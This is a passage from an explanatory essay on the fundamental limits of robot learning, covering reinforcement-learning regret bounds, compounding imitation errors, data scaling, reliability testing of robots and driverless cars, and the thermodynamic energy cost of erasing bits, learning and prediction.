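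The calculation shows that no intelligence could learn from the apple's fall alone which theory is correct. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim as he worded it, because a machine that lists possible theories in order of simplicity could have general relativity on its list before it sees any video, and the frames only have to not rule it out.

Robots can receive a lot of data without getting the information they need. A video of someone plugging in a cable may contain billions of bits but little information about how hard the person pushed. The data processing inequality implies that a better network can't recover information the images don't contain. The robot has to know about such forces already or try plugging in a cable itself.

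### The worst cases for trial and error

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has a precise minimum of its own. Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. Suppose a task has S states and A actions, each attempt lasts H steps, and each step earns at most 1. In the worst case, any algorithm's regret after K attempts is at least

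c√(H³SAK)

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) proves this with c = 1/(48√6) (about 1/118) for tasks whose dynamics may change from step to step, when K is at least HSA. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best algorithms match this rate apart from logarithmic factors. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removes those factors for large K, leaving only a constant factor.

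A robot can need an enormous number of attempts to learn a task. An arm with six joints, each with ten possible positions, has a million states. If every joint can move up, move down or stay still at each step, the arm has 729 possible actions. With 100 steps per attempt, a task of this size can require about 2 × 10¹¹ attempts before the average loss falls below 0.5% of the maximum reward. At ten seconds per attempt, that would take about 67,000 years.

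The proof uses tasks in which one action, in one state and at one moment, is slightly better than the rest. Trying anything else gives no clue about which action that is, as in the patternless problems behind the no-free-lunch theorems. A real robot arm, by contrast, behaves almost the same in neighbouring positions, so the robot can learn about many states from one attempt.

Even very regular dynamics can be hard to learn. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control inputs, plus noise. In *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021), Tsiamis and Pappas proved that the number of samples needed to estimate these weights can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022), Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues extended the result to learning to stabilise a system, which doesn't always require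 knowing all the weights.

The example is a chain of variables with a motor at one end. Each link passes on only a fraction μ of what it receives. The variable at the far end never settles by itself, and random disturbances keep pushing it. The learner doesn't know whether a push from the motor moves that variable forwards or backwards, and it can't stabilise the system if it gets the direction wrong.

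The learner therefore needs only 1 bit, but the chain makes that bit hard to get. With μ = ½ and ten variables, a push of size 1 moves the far end by 1/1,024, while the disturbances have a typical size of 1, so each sample carries less than a millionth of a bit about the direction.

The general bound depends on the controllability index κ, the number of steps that the motors need to influence every variable independently. For μ = ½, pushes about as strong as the disturbances, and a 5% chance of failure, Tsiamis and colleagues' formula gives these minimums:

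| Controllability index κ | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 61 |
| 10 | About 250,000 |
| 20 | About 2.6 × 10¹¹ |

The theorem holds for any learning algorithm and any way of choosing the test pushes, if the pushes' average power is limited and μ is below 1. It describes the hardest system in a class, not a typical one. In this example the disturbances reach only one variable directly, and Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether the problem would be easy if they reached every variable. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that it can still be hard, by describing systems whose weights are easy to estimate but which take exponentially many samples to stabilise.

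Most robots have a much smaller index than the worst systems in the table. A linear approximation of an arm with a motor at every joint has an index of 2, and the cart with its pole has an index of 4. Tsiamis and colleagues also proved that the number of samples grows at most exponentially with the index κ, so systems with a small index are easy to learn if their links are not too weak. A robot that has to control something long and loosely connected from one end is more likely to need a very large number of samples.

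### Why small copying errors can grow

Many robots learn by imitation instead of trial and error. A person demonstrates the task, and a network learns to predict the person's actions. The network's small errors take the robot into situations that differ slightly from the demonstrations, where its errors may be larger.

When actions are discrete, as in choosing the next word of a text, the total error grows at most as a fixed power of the number of steps. When actions are continuous, as a robot's movements are, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*.

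In these tasks, the physics and the expert's policy are smooth, and the system is stable, so the effects of a disturbance die away whether or not the expert is in control. Let ε be the smallest error that a learner can guarantee in the situations the expert visits. When the learner's policy runs for H steps, its error can still grow in proportion to 1.05^H × ε until it reaches a fixed cap. Over 100 steps, or two seconds for a robot that takes 50 actions a second, 1.05^H is about 131.

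In the proof, the learner faces one of two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two variables, and the expert's demonstrations include no errors in the first. To copy the expert, the learner must cancel the second variable's effect on the first. The learner must then handle errors in the first variable with its own correction, a.

For one choice of the proof's parameters, each step multiplies such an error by 1.5 + a in one system and by a − 0.875 in the other, where a depends on the learner's correction. These multipliers always differ by 2.375, so whatever correction the learner chooses, at least one has an absolute value of about 1.19 or more, and errors in that system grow by at least about 19% per step. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would not copy the expert.

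Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. If halving ε takes four times as many demonstrations, making up for a factor of 131 would take about 17,000 times as many.

The theorem applies to a learner that doesn't know the physics and can't practise. The learner's policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any randomness in it must be the same in every state. Under these conditions, the theorem covers every training method, including methods that use the task's scoring rule. A policy with memory can avoid the theorem's limit in this example because it can detect whether its last correction helped.

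The result is stronger for systems that are unstable without control. If such a system has enough variables, errors can grow in proportion to 2^H over H steps under any policy, with or without memory, so twenty steps would multiply an error by about a million. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth in errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert reliably recovers from disturbances.

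In simulations of a stable system built for the proof, the network's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in use rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system's stability kept the effects of those actions from building up. Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into actions, did better than simple imitation, and executing actions in chunks helped further.

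### What chunking and noisy demonstrations repair

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, worked out when such remedies are enough. Robots often use action chunking to cope with slow models, but they found that it also stops errors from compounding if the system is stable without feedback. During a chunk, the policy can't make its mistakes worse by reacting to them, and the system's natural stability shrinks them. With long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task lasts.

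The robot has to carry out the chunk of actions it predicts, since predicting many actions and using only the first doesn't help. The chunks needn't be very long, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants.

Robot arms often meet the stability condition by design. The learned policy chooses where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there and corrects small disturbances. In a simulated task where a robot assembled a frame and hung a tool on it, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Chunking severely hurt performance in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller.

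For unstable systems, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, while recording the actions the expert intended. If noise jerks a car's steering wheel, the recording shows how a good driver recovers. They prove that if half the demonstrations include noise of a suitable size, the trained robot's error when performing the task grows at most in proportion to the task's length.

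In simulations, adding noise to the expert's actions while recording the intended ones worked about as well as methods that repeatedly ask the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached. More noise generally helped, up to a point. Recording the noisy actions instead failed badly.

The proof assumes smooth dynamics, but a robot's motion changes abruptly when its foot strikes the ground or its fingers touch an object. Zhang and colleagues also warn that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks. Still, whether errors grow exponentially in imitation learning depends on how people collect demonstrations and how the robot uses them.

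### What more robot data buys

The theorems above describe worst cases, and researchers have also measured how much real robots improve with more data. Early studies mostly varied the number of different objects and places in the training data. According to *The Curse of Precision* (2026), these studies found that performance with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places follows a power law in that number, so each doubling reduces the remaining error by the same percentage.

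More recent studies vary the total amount of data over a wide range:

- *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) pretrained a model on up to a million robot demonstrations of varied tasks.
- *EgoScale* (2026) used up to 20,000 hours of first-person recordings of people working with their hands, then tested the model on a real robot.
- *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), by AgiBot's research team, tested models on 100 real-robot tasks with unfamiliar scenes and objects and no extra training for each task.
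- *UniWAM* (2026) used up to 5,000 hours of robot data and also tested the effect of adding human recordings.

The last column of the table shows how much more data would halve the gap between the robot's score and a perfect one. It comes from a power law drawn through the first and last scores in each row.

| Study | Smallest and largest amount of data | Score | Data needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
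| *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* | 100,000 to 1 million demonstrations | 0.47 to 0.58 | About 950 times as much |
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | 0.30 to 0.71 | About 11 times as much |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 hours | 17.1% to 44.1% | About 3,300 times as much |
| *UniWAM* | 250 to 5,000 hours | 0.35 to 0.67 | About 21 times as much |

The corresponding exponents are about −0.10, −0.29, −0.09 and −0.23. They don't show which method is best, because the tasks and scoring differ. *EgoScale* and *UniWAM*, for example, score how much of each task the robot completes, while *GE-Act 2.0* counts only successes.

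None of the studies found a plateau. In *GE-Act 2.0*, the success rate rose from 17.1% to 22.6% with 1,200 hours of data, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. The last increase was larger per doubling of data than the earlier ones, so a single power law fits poorly. The models trained on more data also did not all use the same amount of computing, so some of the gain may have come from longer training.

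The type of data matters as well as the amount. AgiBot's team found a strong correlation (0.80) between how much of the training data covered a skill and how well the robot performed it. A second robot supplied less than 2% of the data, yet its success rate rose from 13.4% to 31.1%, which suggests it benefited from the other recordings. In *UniWAM*, human recordings helped only with at least 1,000 hours of robot data.

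Both *EgoScale* and *UniWAM* also found that prediction error on held-out recordings falls steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, and that lower prediction error correlates with better performance on real robots. Researchers can therefore estimate the value of more data without testing a robot each time.

The robotics company Generalist reports a similar law for predicting a robot's next action. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Generalist trained the model's successor, GEN-1, on half a million hours and acknowledges that it still can't do every task. The company also said that some tasks need success rates above 99% to be useful, according to The Robot Report.

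More varied experience may not provide the last bit of reliability. *The Curse of Precision* distinguishes breadth (coping with new objects and places) from depth (performing a physical skill precisely). A robot can improve greatly at one without improving at the other. Precision can take a lot of experience to learn because, when a robot averages independent noisy measurements, it needs a hundred times as many to make the result ten times as precise.

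If the trend in *EgoScale*, the most favourable in the table, continued, reaching a score of 0.999 would take about 5 × 10¹² hours of recordings, or nearly 600 hours from every person on Earth. This forecast extends too far beyond the data to rely on, but it suggests that highly reliable robots will need something besides additional general recordings, such as practice on the particular task.

### Proving that failures are rare

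A robot may become reliable long before tests can show that it is. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance falls to 5% at n ≈ 3/p, because ln 20 ≈ 3. So n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Showing that a robot is 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if it fails once. At one minute per trial, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, which is practical for a robot that packs boxes. Showing that a robot drops a patient less than once in a million lifts takes 3 million lifts without a drop.

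The same calculation applies to driverless cars. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The US rate was then about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

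A commercial fleet can cover such distances much sooner. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Waymo had earlier reported that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers on similar streets have 3.77 crashes per million miles that cause an injury, and 0.21 that cause a serious injury or a death. By the 3/n rule, 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to match the first rate, and 14 million miles without a serious crash to match the second.

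| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The second row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The difference is too large to be due to chance. With 3 observed crashes, the 95% upper limit on the long-run average for that distance is about 8, so the true reduction would still be at least 86%. Waymo's earlier figures for serious crashes were similar, with a 92% reduction after about 170 million miles and 94% after 220 million (Waymo, 2026).

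Bias in the comparison is a bigger concern than chance. Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human rate for injury crashes upward. It makes no such correction for serious crashes, which probably makes its record look slightly worse. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human figures exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results therefore don't show how safely the same cars would drive elsewhere.

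These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer crashes that injure people than human drivers would be on those streets, but they are much weaker evidence about deaths. The serious category counts deaths and injuries together, and at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of the distance Kalra and Paddock's test requires, and a single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

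The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays the same during testing. Strictly, each software update restarts the count, unless engineers can argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Simulated driving and records of near misses can provide evidence sooner, but the conclusion depends on how well they predict real crashes.

Robots that share software can pool their trials as evidence of reliability. A thousand household robots that each handle 100 objects a day would complete 3 million trials in a month. If they broke nothing, that would be enough to show a breakage rate below one in a million. But households would have to accept the robots before that evidence existed.

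## How much energy must learning and acting cost?

Gathering and processing experience takes energy as well as time. Physicists have derived the minimum energy that some kinds of information processing require, whatever the machine is made of. These minimums are all based on the heat that a machine releases when it erases a bit.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the basic limit in 1961, while working at IBM. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give a short derivation. Take a memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, with the same energy in either state. It has 1 bit of entropy, which in thermodynamic units is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). A reset to 0 leaves only one possible state, so the memory's entropy falls to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total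 entropy cannot fall on average, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2

Reliably resetting a random bit of memory takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, which is called the Landauer limit. An unreliable reset can take less energy. If it works only 80% of the time, the memory keeps 0.72 bits of entropy, and the minimum energy falls to 28% of the Landauer limit.

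The 640 by 480 camera described earlier produces about 74 million bits per second. Erasing them one by one would release at least 2 × 10⁻¹³ watts of heat.

### Testing the limit with a single bead

In work first reported in 2012, Bérut and colleagues tested the limit with a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide in water. A laser beam jumped rapidly between two points and held the bead at either the left one, which stood for 0, or the right one, which stood for 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser so that the bead could cross between the points, moved the water to drag the bead to the left, and then restored the laser's power. They used the bead's recorded path to calculate the heat, instead of trying to measure such a small amount directly.

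Slower erasures released less heat. Extrapolating to extremely slow erasures gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. However, a few per cent of the erasures failed, and the heat averages include only the successful ones.

*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) avoided this problem. A computer located a smaller bead every 10 milliseconds and applied electric forces that imitated a landscape with two valleys. The hill between the valleys was high enough that every erasure succeeded. In the slow limit, an erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work.

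They also lowered and raised the hill without tilting the landscape, so the bead was equally likely to end in either valley and the procedure erased nothing. This took only 0.05 kT of work, again with an uncertainty of 0.03, which is strong evidence that the work is needed to erase the bit rather than to move the bead. In some individual runs the work fell below the Landauer limit because random knocks from water molecules helped to move the bead, but the limit applies to the average over many runs.

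These figures include only the work done on the bead. The laser that lit the bead emitted 5 milliwatts. Over a 15-second erasure, that is 0.075 joules, almost 10¹⁹ times the work done on the bead.

### Steps that have no minimum cost

A computing step is logically reversible if its output determines its input. Flipping a bit is reversible, but the AND operation is not, because it gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs.

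Reversible computing steps have no minimum energy requirement because they do not reduce the number of possible states, so the surroundings need not absorb any entropy (Bennett, *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, 2011). For example, a computer can copy a number x onto a blank register by adding x to it, and can later clear the copy by subtracting x. In an experiment that moved electric charge across a resistor, steps that erased no known information released much less than kT ln 2 of energy (described in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, 2019).

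Programmers can rewrite any deterministic program as a series of reversible steps if the computer keeps a copy of the input. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer onto blank memory and runs the program backwards to clear its intermediate results. Bennett notes that the reversible version need not take much more time or memory than the original. In suitable hardware, the heat per step approaches zero as the computer runs more slowly.

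In principle, a robot could plan its movements with almost no heat from computing. But it cannot clear its sensor readings by running its program backwards, because they come from outside and contain random noise. A robot with limited memory that keeps receiving new readings will therefore eventually have to erase some.

### What a bit of information can buy

In the 19th century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny creature, later known as Maxwell's demon, that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. This makes one side hotter, and a heat engine could use the temperature difference to do work. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics.

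Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule. The demon slides a partition into the middle of a box, observes which half contains the molecule, and lets the molecule push the partition back. The molecule takes heat from its surroundings and does kT ln 2 of work. To repeat the cycle, the demon has to reset the bit of memory that recorded the molecule's position. By Landauer's principle, the reset takes at least that much work, so the cycle produces no net work.

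Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, state the general rule. For a machine with surroundings at a single temperature,

work gained ≤ free energy used + kT ln 2 × I

where I is the information, in bits, that the machine measures, and free energy is energy that could do work without any measurement, such as the charge in a battery. If the demon misreads the molecule's position one time in a hundred, it receives 0.919 bits and can gain at most 2.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

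They also proved that measuring and erasing together take at least kT ln 2 × I of energy, but the split between the two depends on the memory. Suppose a memory is a molecule in a box divided into two parts, and the part that stands for 0 takes up four-fifths of the space. Resetting this memory to 0 can take no energy on average, because the molecule ends with more room, but recording the measurement then takes kT ln 2. Landauer's limit therefore applies to erasure alone only when the states of the memory are equivalent, while the limit on the sum holds for either kind of memory. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment on erasure in such an asymmetric memory, again using a bead in a feedback trap.

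The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that a demon could avoid dissipating the energy that erasure requires. Their demon runs one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. The second routine ends by changing a memory bit, known to be "right", back to "left". Each routine is reversible. Bennett replies that both lead back to the same first instruction, so the demon no longer has a record of which one it ran. Merging the two paths erases a bit just as a reset does.

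Earman and Norton also argue that Landauer's principle adds nothing to the second law. Bennett largely accepts that the principle restates that law, but thinks it is useful because it shows which step must dissipate energy. On either view, the limit is as secure as the second law.

A bit of information can supply very little energy. Lifting a 300-gram mug by a metre takes 2.9 joules, so a robot that drew this energy from random heat would need about 10²¹ bits. Information is far more useful for directing energy that is already available. One bit about which of two corridors leads to the charger could give a robot access to a million joules. In Sagawa and Ueda's formula, those joules count as free energy.

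### Engines that run on information

Physicists have built engines that work like Maxwell's demon. In one, a laser trap holds a bead that water molecules constantly knock up and down. Whenever a knock lifts the bead, a controller raises the trap to keep it there. The bead climbs using heat from the water, and on average the controller does no work on the bead.

The second law requires at least one bit for every kT ln 2 of energy gained, which suggests that a finite information rate might be enough for maximum power. Leighton and colleagues, whose passive entropy rate gave the minimum information for precise control, used the same result to show that it is not. Let P be the power divided by kT, and R the information rate in bits per second. Then

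P + τ(P/δ)² ≤ R ln 2/(1 + τR ln 2)

where τ is the time the bead takes to settle in the trap and δ is a measure of its weight. The right side approaches 1/τ as R increases but never reaches it. The table uses values from the experiment, a τ of 0.8 milliseconds and a δ of 0.8.

| Share of maximum power | Minimum bits per second from the second law | Minimum bits per second from the new bound |
|---|---|---|
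| 50% | 490 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 880 | 11,000 |
| 99% | 970 | 120,000 |
| 100% | 980 | No finite rate is enough |

The information rate rises steeply because the bead jitters at every timescale, so catching smaller upward movements requires finer tracking. If the controller used the Landauer minimum energy for every bit, an engine running at 99% of maximum power would use about 126 times as much energy as it gained.

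The bound covers any controller for this type of engine, including one with memory. In simulations, the method from the original experiment fell far short of the bound, partly because it could move the trap in only one way. A more flexible method came close. Even so, the maximum power is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts, so a one-watt motor would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ of these engines.

### The cost of remembering what does not help prediction

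Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, connect energy use with the quality of a machine's memory. They consider a physical system whose state s responds to a changing signal x, such as a vane that turns with the wind. The system's memory is the information that its present state carries about the present signal. Its predictive power is the information that the same state carries about the next signal. When the signal changes,

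average work wasted = kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive power)

The wasted work is the work done on the system minus the part stored as free energy. When the signal changes, the system's state matches it less closely, and some of the free energy from the old match is lost. The loss is proportional to the information that does not carry over to the new signal.

Suppose the wind is equally likely to blow from the left or the right, and a vane records its direction perfectly, giving it 1 bit of memory. If the wind never changes, that bit predicts the next direction and the vane wastes no energy. If each gust differs in direction from the last 11% of the time, the bit's predictive power is 0.5 bits, and each step wastes 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If gusts are independent, the bit is useless for prediction, and each step wastes the full Landauer energy for one bit.

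The vane also loses energy as it settles after each change, so useless memory gives only a lower bound on the total waste. In simple models, Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that useless memory accounts for all the waste when the signal changes very slowly. For faster changes, they found a minimum for its share of the waste.

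Still and colleagues conclude that any system with a memory must predict well to be as energy-efficient as possible. Their proof assumes that the system does not affect the signal it senses. This assumption is reasonable for a weather vane, but a robot's actions change what it senses next.

*Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) defines the work capacity of an environment as the highest average rate at which any agent can extract work from it by exchanging symbols with it. Earlier work had shown that when agents read symbols from a fixed tape, the most efficient agents must predict. Fiderer and colleagues found that when agents' actions affect the symbols they receive, predictive agents are generally inefficient, and the best agents balance prediction against forgetting. This remains true when the agent's memory has a fixed size.

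Prediction can waste energy. Suppose an agent sends out a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns it, flipped 11% of the time. If the agent sends random symbols and forgets them, the replies are as random as the symbols it sent, so it neither gains nor loses work. If it remembers each symbol, it can predict 89% of the replies. But the symbol and the reply together have 1.5 bits of entropy, and the agent has to reduce this to 1 bit before the next round, which takes the energy needed to erase half a bit. The prediction brings no benefit to offset this energy use.

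Fiderer and colleagues' agents have only one task, which is to extract work. Their result shows that saving energy does not by itself give a machine that acts a reason to predict. But a robot can have other reasons. One that predicts where a cup will slide may waste 10⁻²¹ joules on remembering its last push, but it also avoids breaking the cup.

### Heat from learning

Learning changes a machine's memory, so it may also have a minimum energy cost. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, analysed a simple model of a nerve cell that learns to give the right yes-or-no answer to each of a set of inputs. Its adjustable connection strengths, or weights, are physical quantities that heat jostles at random, and learning pushes them towards useful values. In bits, their result is

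information learned ≤ (ΔS + Q/T)/(k ln 2)

where ΔS is the increase in the entropy of the weights and Q is the heat they release. The right side is the total entropy that learning produces. The information learned is the mutual information between the right answers and the cell's answers, summed over the inputs. The bound holds for any learning rule that does not adjust its pushes according to the cell's own answers, whether the rule uses all the examples together or one at a time.

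Their formulas show that a cell with one weight and one example learns more efficiently when the learning force builds up slowly. Suppose the force pushes the average weight to four times the size of its random jitter. The cell then answers correctly about 97% of the time, so it has learned 0.82 bits. If the force switches on suddenly, entropy production is 12.5 times the minimum for erasing one bit, and efficiency is 6.5%. If the force builds up over 100 times the weight's natural settling time, entropy production falls to 1.2 times that minimum, and efficiency rises to 66%.

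In *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, Goldt and Seifert (2017) extended the bound to a network that learns a general rule from a teacher and applies it to new inputs. With many weights and many examples, the simple learning method they studied never reached full efficiency, even when it learned extremely slowly.

Neither result counts the cost of erasing the training data. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, calculated this for a computer that fits a straight line through zero to n data points, keeps the slope and erases everything else. The minimum is

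energy = kT ln 2 × (n × entropy of one data point − entropy of the slope)

With a million data points and 32-bit numbers, the energy required is at most 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Nearly all of it comes from discarding data, because two million numbers go in and only one comes out. Noisier data require more energy because they have more entropy. The last digits of each number contribute a lot because they are almost random. The same is true of fitting the line in many small steps, which is how neural networks learn.

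D'Ambrosia and colleagues also work out how much data to use when a more accurate model attracts more users but takes more energy to train. Noise in the data leaves an error that training cannot remove, so in some cases the gain from more data does not justify the energy. Their minimum energy use applies to a computer that erases its inputs. A reversible program that kept all the data would avoid this minimum for as long as it had room to store it.

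### Bits per joule and the accounting boundary

Takahashi and Hayashi build on several of these results to define two measures in bits per joule. Thermodynamic epiplexity per joule is the number of new bits a machine stores in memory about its surroundings, divided by the energy it uses. Empowerment per joule is the machine's empowerment divided by the energy its actions take.

A machine learns about its surroundings only through its data, so by the data processing inequality it cannot learn more about the surroundings than about the data. A bound like Goldt and Seifert's limits what it learns about the data. If the machine keeps reusing its memory, the memory's average entropy change, ΔS, is zero. The machine can then learn at most 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule of heat released, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature.

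Suppose a robot learns 10¹³ bits, about 90 times as many as OpenVLA's 7 billion parameters can hold at 16 bits each. Learning them must release at least about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules of heat, enough to lift a milligram 3 millimetres.

This limit holds for any learning algorithm, but only if the machine is in steady repeated operation and its memory follows the standard physics of systems in contact with a heat bath. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest that a limit of similar size is plausible for empowerment per joule, but they do not prove one.

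They also describe a way for a machine to seem to beat the limit. The machine is given n bits of memory already set to 0, and it uses reversible steps to copy n bits about its surroundings onto them. If it works slowly enough, it releases almost no heat, so the number of bits it learns per joule can be as high as anyone likes.

Blanking the memory beforehand released the heat, so the minimum of kT ln 2 per bit applies only if the energy accounting includes that step. A robot that leaves the factory with an empty drive could in principle fill it using almost no energy, but once the drive is full, the robot has to erase a bit for each new one it stores.

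Cooling a computer to 3 kelvin cuts the minimum heat released by erasing a bit to about a hundredth of its room-temperature value. But a refrigerator must pump that heat into the warm room, and even a perfect one would bring the total energy used back up to the room-temperature Landauer limit. A limit in bits per joule therefore means little unless it specifies which energy uses are counted.

The boundary also matters for ordinary measurements. The cart described earlier had 3 bits of empowerment. If its motor uses 6 joules per move, that is 0.5 bits per joule. If a 10-watt computer also runs throughout each three-second move, the total rises to 36 joules and the figure falls to 0.08. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting all the energy by default and reporting the machine's idle use separately. They also ask researchers to state the sensor resolution, the length of each trial and the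 time taken.

One worked example compares two language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model could compress a text of a billion tokens by an extra 450 million bits, and training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, which gives a score of about 0.1 bits per joule. But the score depends on the length of the test text. With a text a hundred times as long, the same two models would give a score a hundred times as high, and the saving would be 45 billion bits, more than the larger model's parameters could hold at 16 bits each. The measure can compare models tested on the same text, but it does not show how close either one is to the physical limit.

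Djordjevic (2026) objects in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* that measures of this kind do not distinguish useful from useless information. In Djordjevic's example, one agent learns the bit that determines which action is right, and another memorises an irrelevant bit. Both store 1 bit and use the same energy, but only the first can act well. Takahashi and Hayashi's first measure can avoid this problem if test designers count only task-relevant information, though they must then decide what is relevant.

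### What speed and reliability add

All these minimums apply to very slow processes. In Jun and colleagues' experiment, the work beyond the minimum was inversely proportional to the time the erasure took. A 15-second erasure required about 2.1 kT of work, three times the Landauer minimum, and coming within 1% of the minimum would have taken about 50 minutes. The bead needed most of that time to drift between valleys five thousandths of a millimetre apart, so a smaller memory can be much faster. A computer can also save energy by erasing many bits slowly in parallel, but this takes more hardware.

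Storing a bit reliably requires a barrier between 0 and 1 that random heat rarely overcomes. Bérut and colleagues' bead crossed a barrier of 2.2 kT by itself about every 10 seconds, and one of just over 8 kT about every 50 minutes. Each extra 2.3 kT makes the average wait about ten times as long. At that rate, a robot would need barriers of about 50 kT to store 10¹³ bits for ten years with an average of only one changing by accident.

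A carefully designed device could recover the energy it used to raise and lower a high barrier, but locking a computing step in place dissipates energy. Bennett, following Richard Feynman, notes that a mechanism that locks by releasing energy E runs backwards with probability e^(−E/kT). Reducing that probability to one in 10¹⁵ requires releasing about 35 kT, or 50 times the Landauer limit.

If a simple memory released the full 50 kT of its energy barrier as heat each time it stored a bit, storing the robot's 10¹³ bits would produce about 2 × 10⁻⁶ joules of heat. The same energy would lift the 300-gram mug by less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

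## How close are robots' computers to the physical limits?

Every irreversible step in a computer releases heat, so a robot's thermodynamic throughput, the rate at which it can take in energy and shed heat, limits how many of these steps it can perform per second. By the Landauer limit, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 100-watt computer can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²² bits per second. This limit holds for any program, but it does not cover reversible steps.

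### How far a robot's computer is from the Landauer limit

The Jetson T5000 is the processor module in the Jetson AGX Thor, the robot computer discussed earlier in connection with delay. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives its peak speed as 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations per second at up to 130 watts. That is about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per 100 watts. The advertised figure of 2,070 trillion relies on skipping zeros in the calculation.

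The comparison also depends on how many bits one operation erases. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that an efficient chip switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors per 4-bit operation. The lower figure is for a bare 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any moment. The upper figure allows for the control circuits around the multiplier.

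If each switch erases one bit, the computer erases between 2.4 × 10¹⁶ and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ bits per second for each 100 watts it uses. The Landauer limit allows a rate 15,000 to 1.5 million times higher. A better circuit might erase only the 4 bits of the previous result, and counting only those bits, the limit would be about 10 million times higher than the actual rate.

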